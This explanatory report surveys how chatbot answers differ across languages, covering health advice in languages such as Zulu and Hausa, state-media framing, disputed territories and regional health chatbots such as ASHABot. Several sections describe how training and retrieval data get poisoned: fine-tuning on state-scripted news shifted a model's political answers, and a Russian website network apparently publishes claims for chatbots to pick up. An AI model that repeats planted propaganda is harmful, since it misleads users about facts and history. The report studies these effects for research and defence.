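Suppose the mother in South Africa asks a chatbot in Zulu whether to stop breastfeeding, and her nurse asks the same question in English. If one answer is to stop and the other is to continue, at least one answer is wrong, because the same national guidelines apply to both. Researchers have measured how often health answers differ across languages, though mostly with simpler questions and in languages with far more text than Zulu.

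### Correctness, consistency and verifiability

*Correctness* is the share of answers that match a reference answer, such as one from a doctor. *Cross-lingual consistency* is how far answers to the same question agree across languages. *Verifiability*, in this research, is how well a model judges someone else's claim, for example by accepting that smoking causes lung cancer and rejecting the claim that cow urine cures it. The term doesn't refer to whether readers can check an answer's sources.

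Knowing how often a chatbot is correct in two languages doesn't tell us how consistent it is. Suppose it answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right in English and 80 right in Swahili. It can't be right in both languages on more than 80 questions. If its 10 English mistakes and 20 Swahili mistakes all fall on different questions, it is right in both languages on only 70. For any two accuracies *a* and *b*, the share of questions that a system gets right in both languages lies between

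*a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*.

Answers can also agree when both are wrong. If the chatbot's 10 English mistakes are all on questions it also gets wrong in Swahili, the two sets of answers agree on 90 questions, including 10 where both are wrong. If none of the mistakes overlap, they agree on 70. The same two scores are therefore consistent with any level of agreement from 70 to 90 percent, and finding the true figure requires comparing the answers question by question. Most studies publish only a score for each language.

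### The first health comparisons

Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2024), in *Better to Ask in English*, translated three sets of health questions with expert answers into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They put the questions to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and used software to compare its answers with the experts'. Compared with English, 18 percent fewer answers were rated more comprehensive and appropriate than the expert's, averaged over the three sets and three languages.

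An answer can drop out of the top category and still be right, so this doesn't mean 18 percent fewer correct answers. The figure is also an average, and the drop was much larger in Hindi (about 34 percent) than in Spanish (about 9 percent). The contradictions are more worrying. On one of the three sets, GPT-3.5 contradicted the expert 3 times in English, 5 times in Spanish, 14 times in Chinese and 47 times in Hindi.

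GPT-3.5 was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones outside English. On another set, it scored 0.73 in English and 0.62 to 0.67 in the other languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Jin and colleagues also measured consistency, but they did so by asking a question ten times in the same language, so a model that contradicted its English answer in Hindi all ten times would count as perfectly consistent. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

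In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked four models 426 questions about diseases, in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. One question was whether stopping denosumab, an osteoporosis drug, raises the risk of spinal fractures. They then used GPT-4o to split each answer into five parts and compare each part with the matching part of the English answer. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent parts, averaged over the four models.

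| Part of the answer | German | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to the question | 22.7 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Health benefits and outcomes | 42.5 | 53.9 | 49.0 |
| Guidelines and evidence | 54.5 | 63.3 | 57.6 |
| Cautions for individual patients | 68.4 | 76.6 | 73.2 |
| Public health and professional advice | 61.1 | 67.0 | 59.1 |

The direct answer changed between languages much less often than the guidelines and evidence given with it. A Turkish speaker would usually get the same answer as an English speaker, but often with different support or none.

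"Inconsistent" here covers not only contradictions but also partial agreement, unrelated content and missing parts. Turkish answers, for example, often left out the guidelines. Some differences were serious. An English answer described glacier milk powder as an unproven hangover remedy, while the Turkish answer said it can relieve the symptoms. In another case, the English answer defined moderate coffee drinking as three to four cups a day and the Chinese answer as one to two.

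These percentages don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from language. The team didn't measure how much two English answers differ when someone rewords the question, and long answers vary a lot anyway. German has plenty of text, yet its figures are not far below those for Turkish, so a shortage of text can't be the main explanation. They also didn't test which of two conflicting answers was right.

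In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) took 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British or European regulators had authorised and translated them with GPT-4o-mini. They then asked seven models, in 21 languages, whether the evidence supported each claim. Accuracy tended to fall as a language's syntactic distance from English, a measure of differences in grammar such as word order, grew. It was about 97 percent in English, 92 percent in Korean and 89 percent in Persian, though Portuguese did slightly better than English, at about 98 percent.

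Every claim in the multilingual test was true, however, so a model that answered "supported" every time would have scored 100 percent. The lower Persian score could mean that the models had less knowledge to draw on in Persian, or only that they were less likely to answer "supported" whatever the claim. Adding false claims to the test would help distinguish these explanations. The 21 languages came from Europe, Asia and the Middle East, so the trend is weak evidence about Hausa or Twi. Part of the apparent effect of grammatical distance may also come from something else, such as a different script or less training text.

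### What newer models do

The best recent evidence comes from *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 1,000 medical examples in each of nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu. Software translated the English originals, and two medical experts fluent in both languages reviewed every translation. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether one medical statement followed from another. The table shows how far average accuracy fell below its level in English.

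| Language | Average loss compared with English (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The averages combine two very different groups of models. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 79 and 84 percent across Thai, Swahili and Zulu. That was only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their average in the six better-resourced languages. None of the open or medically specialised models scored above 60 percent in the same three languages. Including Thai makes the commercial models' gap smaller than it would be for Swahili and Zulu alone.

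Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, both open models, averaged about 65 percent over the nine languages. But Qwen scored 26.8 points lower in the other three languages than in the better-resourced group, while Gemma scored 9.7 points lower. The three medical models dropped by between 13.6 and 20.8 points, so extra medical training didn't make up for weak Swahili or Zulu.

Chen and colleagues also had ten models write their own answers, which another language model scored from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the better-resourced languages and 4.35 in the less-resourced ones. But across all ten models, the share of answers scoring below 3 rose from 10.3 percent in English to 47.2 percent in Swahili and 59.7 percent in Zulu, largely because of wrong medical terms and poor fluency.

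The scoring model is a weak point. Medical experts checked its scores in only three languages, and its scores agreed well with theirs in Thai but very poorly in Japanese. Nobody checked the scores in Swahili or Zulu. The multiple-choice results don't depend on a scoring model, so they are better evidence that the commercial models are stable.

Similar scores across languages don't prove that the answers agree. A model that scored 86 percent in English and 84 percent in Zulu could be right in only one of the two languages on as many as 30 percent of questions. The real figure is probably much lower, because hard questions tend to be hard in every language.

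*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on two multilingual tests. It reports lower scores in several languages with fewer resources, but English scores were not consistently the highest. One of the tests, XMedBench, takes its questions from different sources in different languages. It uses original local material for four languages and translations from English for Hindi and Arabic, according to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026). A model may therefore score higher in another language than in English simply because that language's exam is easier.

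For the newest models, companies often publish only an average score across languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0 percent on a general-knowledge exam in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model would get the same average if it scored only 60 percent in Yoruba and averaged 94.8 percent in the other 41 languages.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a help page for older models, is more informative because it lists scores by language. Claude Opus 4 reached 97 percent of its English score in Hindi, 90 percent in Swahili and 79 percent in Yoruba. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 46 percent in Yoruba. The newer model is probably much better in Yoruba, but the average doesn't show how much.

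### Twelve questions in Hausa

People without reliable internet may have to use a small model that runs on a local computer. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested five such models and one of Google's larger Gemini models. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English, and a fluent speaker wrote Hausa versions. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The correct answer is no, because standard treatment takes six months and stopping early can lead to drug resistance.

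Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's national guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one, and −1 for a harmful one.

| Models | Average in English | Average in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small local models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One Gemini model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Among the small models, MedGemma 4B, which has extra medical training, returned nothing for most Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answered in Swahili. Other answers were fluent but wrong, which is more dangerous because a reader might follow them. The raters judged 5 percent of the small models' English answers harmful. They originally labeled 38 percent of the Hausa answers harmful, but the figure fell to 25 percent after the team settled on a rule for unintelligible answers.

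Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that the problem is the small models, not Hausa, since the Gemini model did well in both languages. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Six models answering 12 questions in two languages should produce 144 answers, but the team scored only 128 because some requests to the Gemini model failed. The published averages fit exactly if all 16 missing answers came from that model and it answered only the four tuberculosis questions in each language. Its Hausa score of 1.75 would then come from three correct answers and one partially correct answer.

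HealMed supports the same conclusion more strongly, though in Swahili and Zulu. The Hausa study's main strength is its reference answers, which come from the country where most of the likely users live.

### When answers should differ

Most of the other tests translate questions from English and apply the same answer in every language, so a mistranslated question can look like a mistake by the model. When native speakers checked 50 of the Turkish questions in the four-language study, they found 16 percent unsatisfactory. Some of the "inconsistent" Turkish answers may therefore have been reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

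Even careful translations leave some doubt about test scores. In HealMed, reviewers changed only about 1 percent of the words in the Zulu version, yet models' scores on the separate datasets moved up or down by an average of 5.8 points. A few words can change the answer to a medical question, but some of that movement may be chance, because the average ignores direction and so random rises and falls don't cancel out.

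Exam questions are also tidier than real ones. They include the relevant facts and often a list of possible answers. Someone in Kumasi might mix Twi with English, misspell the name of a medicine and forget to mention that the patient is pregnant. A model that does well on the exam can still fail to check whether the patient is pregnant.

When a test question is translated and its answer is kept, the answer still reflects one country's guidance, so a model that gave South Africa's advice on HIV and breastfeeding could lose the point. HealMed's experts checked whether the translations kept the meaning of the English, but this doesn't solve the problem. Bui and colleagues describe a similar case in India, where a chatbot gave women sexual and reproductive health advice in local languages. Its dietary advice lost marks under HealthBench's criteria because it didn't match a list of fish sold in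 the United States, and its breastfeeding advice lost marks because it left out American federal law.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should stay the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. At least 75 percent of the anthropologists in each country preferred answers adapted to the culture. Doctors and other medical professionals were divided, as were language-technology researchers. Among the medical professionals, 65 percent in Germany preferred consistent answers, while 57 percent in the United States preferred adapted ones.

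Neither option mentions the country, which matters more than the language in the breastfeeding case. A fair test would require answers to agree across languages within one country and would take its reference answers from that country's guidelines.

### Missing facts or weak language skills?

When a model gives a good answer in English and a bad one in Hausa, it may lack the fact, or it may handle Hausa badly. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that African languages had the lowest average scores with every model on a group of tests that included translation and reading comprehension. This is some evidence of weak language skills, because tests like these give the model the text it has to work on and so require little or no local knowledge.

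In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both causes at once. Native speakers wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate, in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. The team asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and checked the answers against official statistics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English and Yoruba, averaged over eight models.

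| Language of the question | About the United States | About the United Kingdom | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, models score about 30 points lower on Nigerian facts than on American ones. Switching from English to Yoruba lowers scores on Nigerian facts by about 9 points, so Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than weak language skills. Even the strongest models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, each answered 28 percent of the Nigerian questions correctly in English.

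The 9-point loss for Nigeria is small mainly because the models answered so few questions about it correctly before the switch to Yoruba. With the switch, they lost a little under half of their correct answers about each of the three countries. The small gap in points for Nigeria therefore doesn't show that the models perform well in Yoruba. A model that answered every question wrong in every language would have no gap at all, and if its wrong answers were the same in each language, it would also appear perfectly consistent.

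The team also let the models answer in English while keeping the questions in the Nigerian languages. Accuracy changed little, by −0.9 to +1.9 points. This rules out only trouble with writing the answer, because the model still had to understand the Yoruba question and recall the fact from it. The team goes further and takes the result as proof that a model that fails in Yoruba doesn't know the fact. The low scores on questions entirely in English are better evidence that the facts are missing.

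It is unclear how far this applies to other subjects. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 draw on a single survey report, and none is a request for medical advice. In the team's English-language test covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 26 percent of questions about statistics, 96 percent of those about culture and 98 percent of those about politics. But *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes another test in which models had difficulty with African cultural questions even in English. The results may differ because capitals and landmarks are much better known than everyday customs.

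The Nigerian statistics are also all public, mostly in tables inside PDF reports, and Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn poorly from such tables. If a model lacks a fact, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody has published it.

Researchers could separate the possible causes by asking each question several times, with and without a short passage that contains the answer. The patterns below assume the passage is in the same language as the question.

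| Pattern of answers | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Wrong in English and Hausa from memory, right in both with the passage | The model never learned the fact |
| Right in English from memory, wrong in Hausa even with the passage | The model handles Hausa badly |
| Right in English from memory, wrong in Hausa, right in Hausa with the passage | The model knows the fact but can't recall it from a Hausa question |
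| Right in Hausa with the passage, wrong when it has to search | No suitable page exists, or the search misses it |

Researchers would have to add reference material and see whether answers improve before they could blame poor answers on its absence. They could choose 100 local health topics with no reliable page in Hausa, publish pages on a random 50, and ask a model about all 100 before and after publication, with search on. If the Hausa answers improved only on the 50 topics with new pages, the missing pages were a cause. If nothing changed, the problem would be the model's Hausa or the search.

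Search could well be the obstacle. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, one search model in *AfrIFact* scored 0.59 in English and 0.39 in Twi at placing relevant health documents near the top of its results. The researchers would therefore also need to record whether the chatbot retrieved the new pages.

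## How the framing of contested subjects changes with language

A chatbot's answers about wars, borders and governments can differ between languages in their facts or in their framing. This makes them harder to compare than health answers, which readers can usually check against a guideline. For example, a chatbot changes a fact if it tells English speakers that Russian troops killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha but tells Russian speakers that Ukraine staged the killings. If it gives both groups the same facts but puts a different cause, culprit or name first, it changes only the framing.

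Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, asked GPT-4 in Russian and Ukrainian which country Crimea belongs to. In Russian it chose Russia and added that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. In Ukrainian it chose Ukraine and added that Russia's annexation was illegal. Both answers fit the facts that Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and that most of the world considers it part of Ukraine. The first emphasises control and the second emphasises law, and this difference in emphasis became opposite answers because the instructions forced GPT-4 to pick one country.

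### Government scripts in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace such differences to the text that models learn from. Their main case is China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the news. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Then they searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models.

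To compare two documents, they counted every five-word sequence in each and calculated the cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* and *b* are the two lists of counts. The score is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they are identical. The team counted anything from 0.2 upwards as a match. For two articles of equal length with no repeated sequences, that means sharing a fifth of them.

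About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other pages.

Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That ratio counts copied wording on any site, but counts only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for copied Wikipedia wording on any site too, the ratio was 12 to one, which is still large.

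Companies keep their training data secret, so the team tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state material was probably in their training data.

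To test whether such text changes answers, the team continued training Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted but still state-controlled news on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. Almost 80 percent of the time, the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered Chinese-language questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did. The other two sets of text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

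When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China "a democratic country". When trained on the same number of ordinary web pages instead, it still called China autocratic.

The experiment shows that scripted text can shift a model's answers, but it may overstate how large the effect is in commercial models. Text that comes last tends to influence a model most, and here that was the added Chinese text.

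The team then compared commercial models' answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated so that both were in the same language, without knowing which answer came from the question asked in Chinese. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

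### Why a language written mostly in one country is more exposed

No government can control most of what people write in Spanish. If Cuba's state newspapers all describe an event the same way, a model still learns from newspapers in Madrid, Bogotá and Mexico City. Turkmen has no comparable supply of outside text, so Turkmenistan's government can shape much of a model's Turkmen training text by publishing its own account and preventing others from publishing theirs.

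A language with little text is also more exposed to the framing of a single source. If a broadcaster added 10,000 news stories of 500 tokens each to the 10.6 million tokens of Twi in FineWeb2, the stories would make up nearly a third of the total. The same number of stories in English would make no noticeable difference to the English total.

Waight and colleagues tested the idea in 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its national language's speakers. They asked four commercial models about 134 political questions per country, in that language and in English, and used a language model to judge which answer was more favourable to the country. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were generally more favourable than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable.

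These models are now old, but the team's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, in Good Authority, reports that GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries.

Countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that state media cause the pattern. But the team didn't find the pattern when it asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so models are probably not just more polite about governments in some languages.

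South Africa was the only African country among the 37, so the results provide little evidence about Twi, Hausa or Tigrinya. Twi is concentrated in one country, Ghana, but Ghana has many independent news outlets. Tigrinya is spoken in both Eritrea, which allows no independent press, and Ethiopia, so neither government controls all Tigrinya text.

A smaller study of vaccine schedules by the same team suggests that public health bodies, like governments, can shape answers in a language used mainly in their own country.

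### Who owns a disputed territory?

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch's BorderLines test covers 251 disputed territories, including Crimea. The test has 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages, such as whether Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco. Software translated the questions about each territory into the main languages of the countries that claim it.

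The test's *consistency* score is the share of pairs of answers that name the same country. If a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the score is 33 percent. GPT-4 averaged 70.8 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for random guessing.

The *bias* score measures whether the answer favours the country whose language the question is in:

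bias = 100 × (*C* − *N*) / *N*,

where *C* is how often the model names the country in control when asked in that country's language, and *N* is how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. GPT-4 named the country in control 76.9 percent of the time in that country's language and 63.2 percent in the others, for a score of about 22. Telling it to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper lowered the score to about 10, and telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to about 34.

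A retrieval version, BordIRlines, tests whether giving models documents helps. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question and varied the languages the paragraphs came from. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Languages of the paragraphs | Consistency (%) | Bias score |
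|---|---|---|
| No paragraphs | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| The question's language | 76.9 | 12.4 |
| The question's language and English | 83.2 | 4.2 |
| English only | 90.1 | 10.9 |
| All claimants' languages and English | 85.2 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o was less consistent when given paragraphs only in the question's language, probably because each language edition gave it a somewhat different account. English paragraphs produced the most agreement but left most of the bias. Paragraphs in all the claimants' languages nearly removed the bias. But the bias score of Command-R 7B, a much smaller model, rose from 3.5 with no paragraphs to 40.9 with paragraphs in all the relevant languages.

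Framing can change with the language of the question even when the source stays the same. For questions about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, GPT-4o received the same neutral English paragraph whatever language the question was in. It chose Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, stressing Vietnam's "well-established" claims, and chose China when asked in Chinese, stressing China's administration of the islands.

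One remedy is to make the model weigh conflicting documents before it answers. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered BorderLines questions more consistently with this method than with ordinary retrieval.

All of these methods need documents to draw on. For the three territories with questions in Tigrinya, the searches found seven Tigrinya paragraphs, all from one article. Across the whole test, they found 3,376 English paragraphs.

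### How a few editors controlled Croatian Wikipedia

Adding documents in a local language brings in a local point of view, but it may be the view of very few people. For much of the 2010s, a small group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and used their powers to block editors who disagreed with them. In 2014 fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month, so a few allies were enough to dominate the site.

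Under their control, articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. One described the Jasenovac concentration camp, where the regime murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma, as a collection and labour camp.

Croatian newspapers exposed the problem in 2013, and the education minister warned students not to rely on Croatian Wikipedia. The group lost control only in 2020 and 2021, when the wider Wikimedia community banned one leading administrator from all its projects, Croatian editors removed others from their posts, and volunteers began to correct the articles. An evaluation for the Wikimedia Foundation found that the group had also used fake accounts to make its support look larger.

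Unlike smaller languages, Croatian had journalists who investigated the site, editors who were ready to take over, and closely related Serbian and Bosnian editions that readers could compare. In an edition with no active editors, like the Tigrinya one, a single person could rewrite the history articles without anyone objecting. Nobody seems to have measured how far language models absorbed the Croatian group's version of events.

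### Planted propaganda or a lack of alternatives?

The Croatian administrators were writing for human readers, but a newer concern is that governments publish text mainly for AI systems to find. The concern centres on the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than at people.

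NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34 percent of their responses, debunked them in 48 percent and refused to answer in 18 percent, according to Ridl, an online publication about Russia. Only 56 of the 450 responses linked to the network's sites, so most of the responses that repeated a claim didn't cite the network.

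*LLMs grooming or data voids?* puts most of the blame on data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in English from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Five percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. All 34 Pravda citations were in answers to very specific questions, often about details that only Pravda sites had covered. The researchers argue that a successful planting campaign would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

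That argument isn't decisive, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish on subjects nobody else covers. Planting and data voids can therefore produce the same pattern. The Global Disinformation Index treats them as parts of one problem in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers. The gap between 5 and 70 percent probably has a lot to do with the choice of questions, so neither figure measures what an ordinary user would see.

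Both explanations also leave out the ordinary output of state media. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 18 percent of answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links to the Pravda network. The share of answers with state-attributed sources was similar in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian.

Russian, which that study didn't test, gave a very different result in Latvia. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the country's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 percent of Russian answers, 9.8 percent of English answers and 4.0 percent of Latvian ones. The rate didn't rise before the election, and the researchers mainly blame how the assistants retrieve sources.

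Russian has far more text than Latvian, so a general shortage of text can't explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that Russian state media publish a great deal in Russian, and the assistants search in the language of the question. Latvian is written mostly in one small country with a free press. The citation count doesn't show how many answers were misleading.

Researchers could separate the causes by blocking the Pravda sites from a search tool and asking the same questions again. If the false claims disappeared, those sites had supplied them. If the claims still appeared, drawn from other sites, blocking one network would achieve little. Researchers could also add reliable pages on half of the neglected topics, as in the test suggested for Hausa, to see how much the gaps in coverage matter. Neither test would show why the network exists, but developers don't need to know that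 to exclude an unreliable site.

### English as another local framing

Most of these studies compare other languages with English, which can make English look neutral. A commentator on the blog flyingpenguin objects that English text carries its own national stories, such as the American legend of George Washington. The same problem affects English accounts of Ghanaian history. Ghanaians often call the Asante's 1900 war against the British the Yaa Asantewaa War, after the queen mother who led it. British writers called it the Ashanti Uprising, which implies that Britain was already the rightful ruler. If a model took the British name from English text and translated it into Twi, Twi readers would get the British framing.

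The objection is sound, but it doesn't make all framings equally reliable. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern across countries when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, so the link with press freedom doesn't depend on treating English as neutral. English-language writers also publicly challenge their own governments' accounts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, justifies filtering Russian text about the war and about gay and transgender people on similar grounds, arguing that the text is one-sided because the law suppresses other views, not because Russians all agree.

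This is a better test than distance from the English version because it depends on whether people could have published a different account. Developers would have to apply it to every language for it to be fair, and they couldn't use it to decide which of several freely published accounts is right.

Other disagreements are about facts, like the one over vaccines and autism. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) asked six chatbots seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms in 29 percent of its Russian answers, or two of the seven. Western models never endorsed propaganda outright, but in 5 to 19 percent of cases they presented well-documented facts as a matter of perspective. Samokhodskyi argues that this creates doubt where the evidence is clear.

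With territorial claims, a chatbot can avoid much of the problem by giving the same facts in every language instead of choosing one owner. For Crimea, it can state who controls the territory, which country most governments recognise as its owner and what each side claims, whether it answers in Russian, Ukrainian or English. The place names and the order of the facts may still vary with the language.

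## How regional health partnerships supply their own sources

A chatbot can give the same facts in every language only if someone has decided what those facts are. Some health services do this themselves by compiling a collection of approved documents, so their guidance no longer has to outrank American websites to reach patients. But someone still has to choose the documents, translate them and handle questions they don't answer, and any of these steps can go wrong.

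### How to build an approved collection

ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot for Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), who are community health workers in Rajasthan, in north-western India. ASHAs are volunteers who advise village families on pregnancy, vaccination and contraception after three or four weeks of initial training. In *ASHABot* (2024), Ramjee, Meena and colleagues describe how they built the chatbot with the Indian nonprofit Khushi Baby, using OpenAI's GPT-4. ASHABot is a good example of the steps involved because they also report what went wrong.

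The team's first step was to choose documents, starting with the ASHAs' seven-part training module. Khushi Baby then collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. The chatbot couldn't answer 76 of them, mainly because the module didn't cover the subject, so the team added documents on those subjects and repeated the process. Testing this way before launch reveals gaps that a team would otherwise discover afterward. The researchers and the nonprofit decided what went into the collection, but they used the ASHAs' questions to find what was missing.

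Local government officials approved ASHABot before the team gave it to ASHAs, and its collection included government guidelines. In a pilot with 374 questions, testers marked nine answers as inaccurate, three of them because of discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. The team added doctor-verified answers and set the chatbot to prioritize recent additions, so the doctors' answers overrode the official text on those points. That was probably safest for patients, but the government still needs to correct the original documents because ASHAs also consult printed handbooks.

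Translation caused more trouble than the documents did. *Asha* is also the Hindi word for hope, and the software translated a question about ASHAs as one about hope, which the chatbot couldn't answer. Speech recognition transcribed Antara, a contraceptive injection, as "Anna". The team started a small dictionary for such words and gave GPT-4 both the Hindi question and its English translation. This helped when one ASHA asked about a baby's slow breathing (*saans*) and the software transcribed it as "slow mother-in-law" (*saas*). GPT-4 corrected the mistake and answered the question about breathing.

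Testers also found the chatbot's Hindi "too pure", meaning too formal for everyday use. The team switched from Microsoft's translation software to GPT-4, whose translations Khushi Baby's staff found slightly easier to understand in a comparison of 26 answers. Hindi has plenty of text and good commercial tools, but translation software has handled Tigrinya medical terms badly, so a Tigrinya service would need a much longer dictionary and clinicians who could check it.

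Engineers then set up retrieval, deciding how long the passages are, how many the model receives and how closely a passage must match the question. If the software misses the right passage, the model may refuse to answer or, worse, answer confidently from the wrong one.

The designers also decide when the chatbot should refuse. ASHABot's team set a cautious threshold, and the chatbot replied "I don't know" to 75 of the 374 pilot questions, or 20 percent, mostly because of errors in translation or speech recognition. It answered the other 299 and got nine wrong, or 3 percent. A looser threshold would reduce refusals but probably allow more wrong answers.

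The 3 percent figure may be too low, because Khushi Baby's field workers, not doctors, marked most of those answers. Two doctors on the team later checked other samples. One scored accuracy at 94 percent across 63 answers, and the other at 85 percent across 100.

*MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant in English, Hindi and Assamese that answers routine questions but directs women with certain symptoms to same-day or emergency care. Clinical and public health experts from the partner organisations helped set the requirements. Deciding how urgent each symptom is takes medical judgement, but software has to apply that judgement to short messages that mix languages and leave out details such as the stage of pregnancy. The most dangerous failure is to treat heavy bleeding as a routine question.

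Someone also has to keep the collection up to date. Doctors on ASHABot's research team approved each addition. When a ministry changes a recommended dose, whoever maintains the collection must find every passage and translation that contains the old one. If nobody has that job after the research project ends, the chatbot will keep giving the old dose and attributing it to the ministry.

### When the nurses don't reply

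ASHABot was supposed to pass questions it couldn't answer to auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. The software sent each question to several of them, checked for agreement among at least three, and sent the ASHA the majority answer.

Ramjee and colleagues tried this with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives for 107 days in 2024. The ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 of them. The nurse-midwives reached a consensus on only 19 of these. Those answers took more than two days on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the information elsewhere.

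The nurse-midwives had good reasons for not replying. Nobody paid them for the extra work, and some questions were impossible to answer as written. One question about a dose, for example, didn't specify whether the patient was the mother or the newborn. Some nurse-midwives also feared that a wrong answer, or an admission that they didn't know, would count against them. A service that depends on human backup has to pay people for their time and make it safe for them to say they don't know.

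A majority vote can also be wrong. One ASHA believed that iron tablets should be taken at night after food, while the chatbot recommended the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her. Ramjee and colleagues consider the chatbot's answer correct. If enough nurse-midwives had shared the ASHA's belief, a vote would have confirmed it. Doctors had to approve an answer before it entered the permanent collection, but the ASHA received the result of the vote without waiting for their approval.

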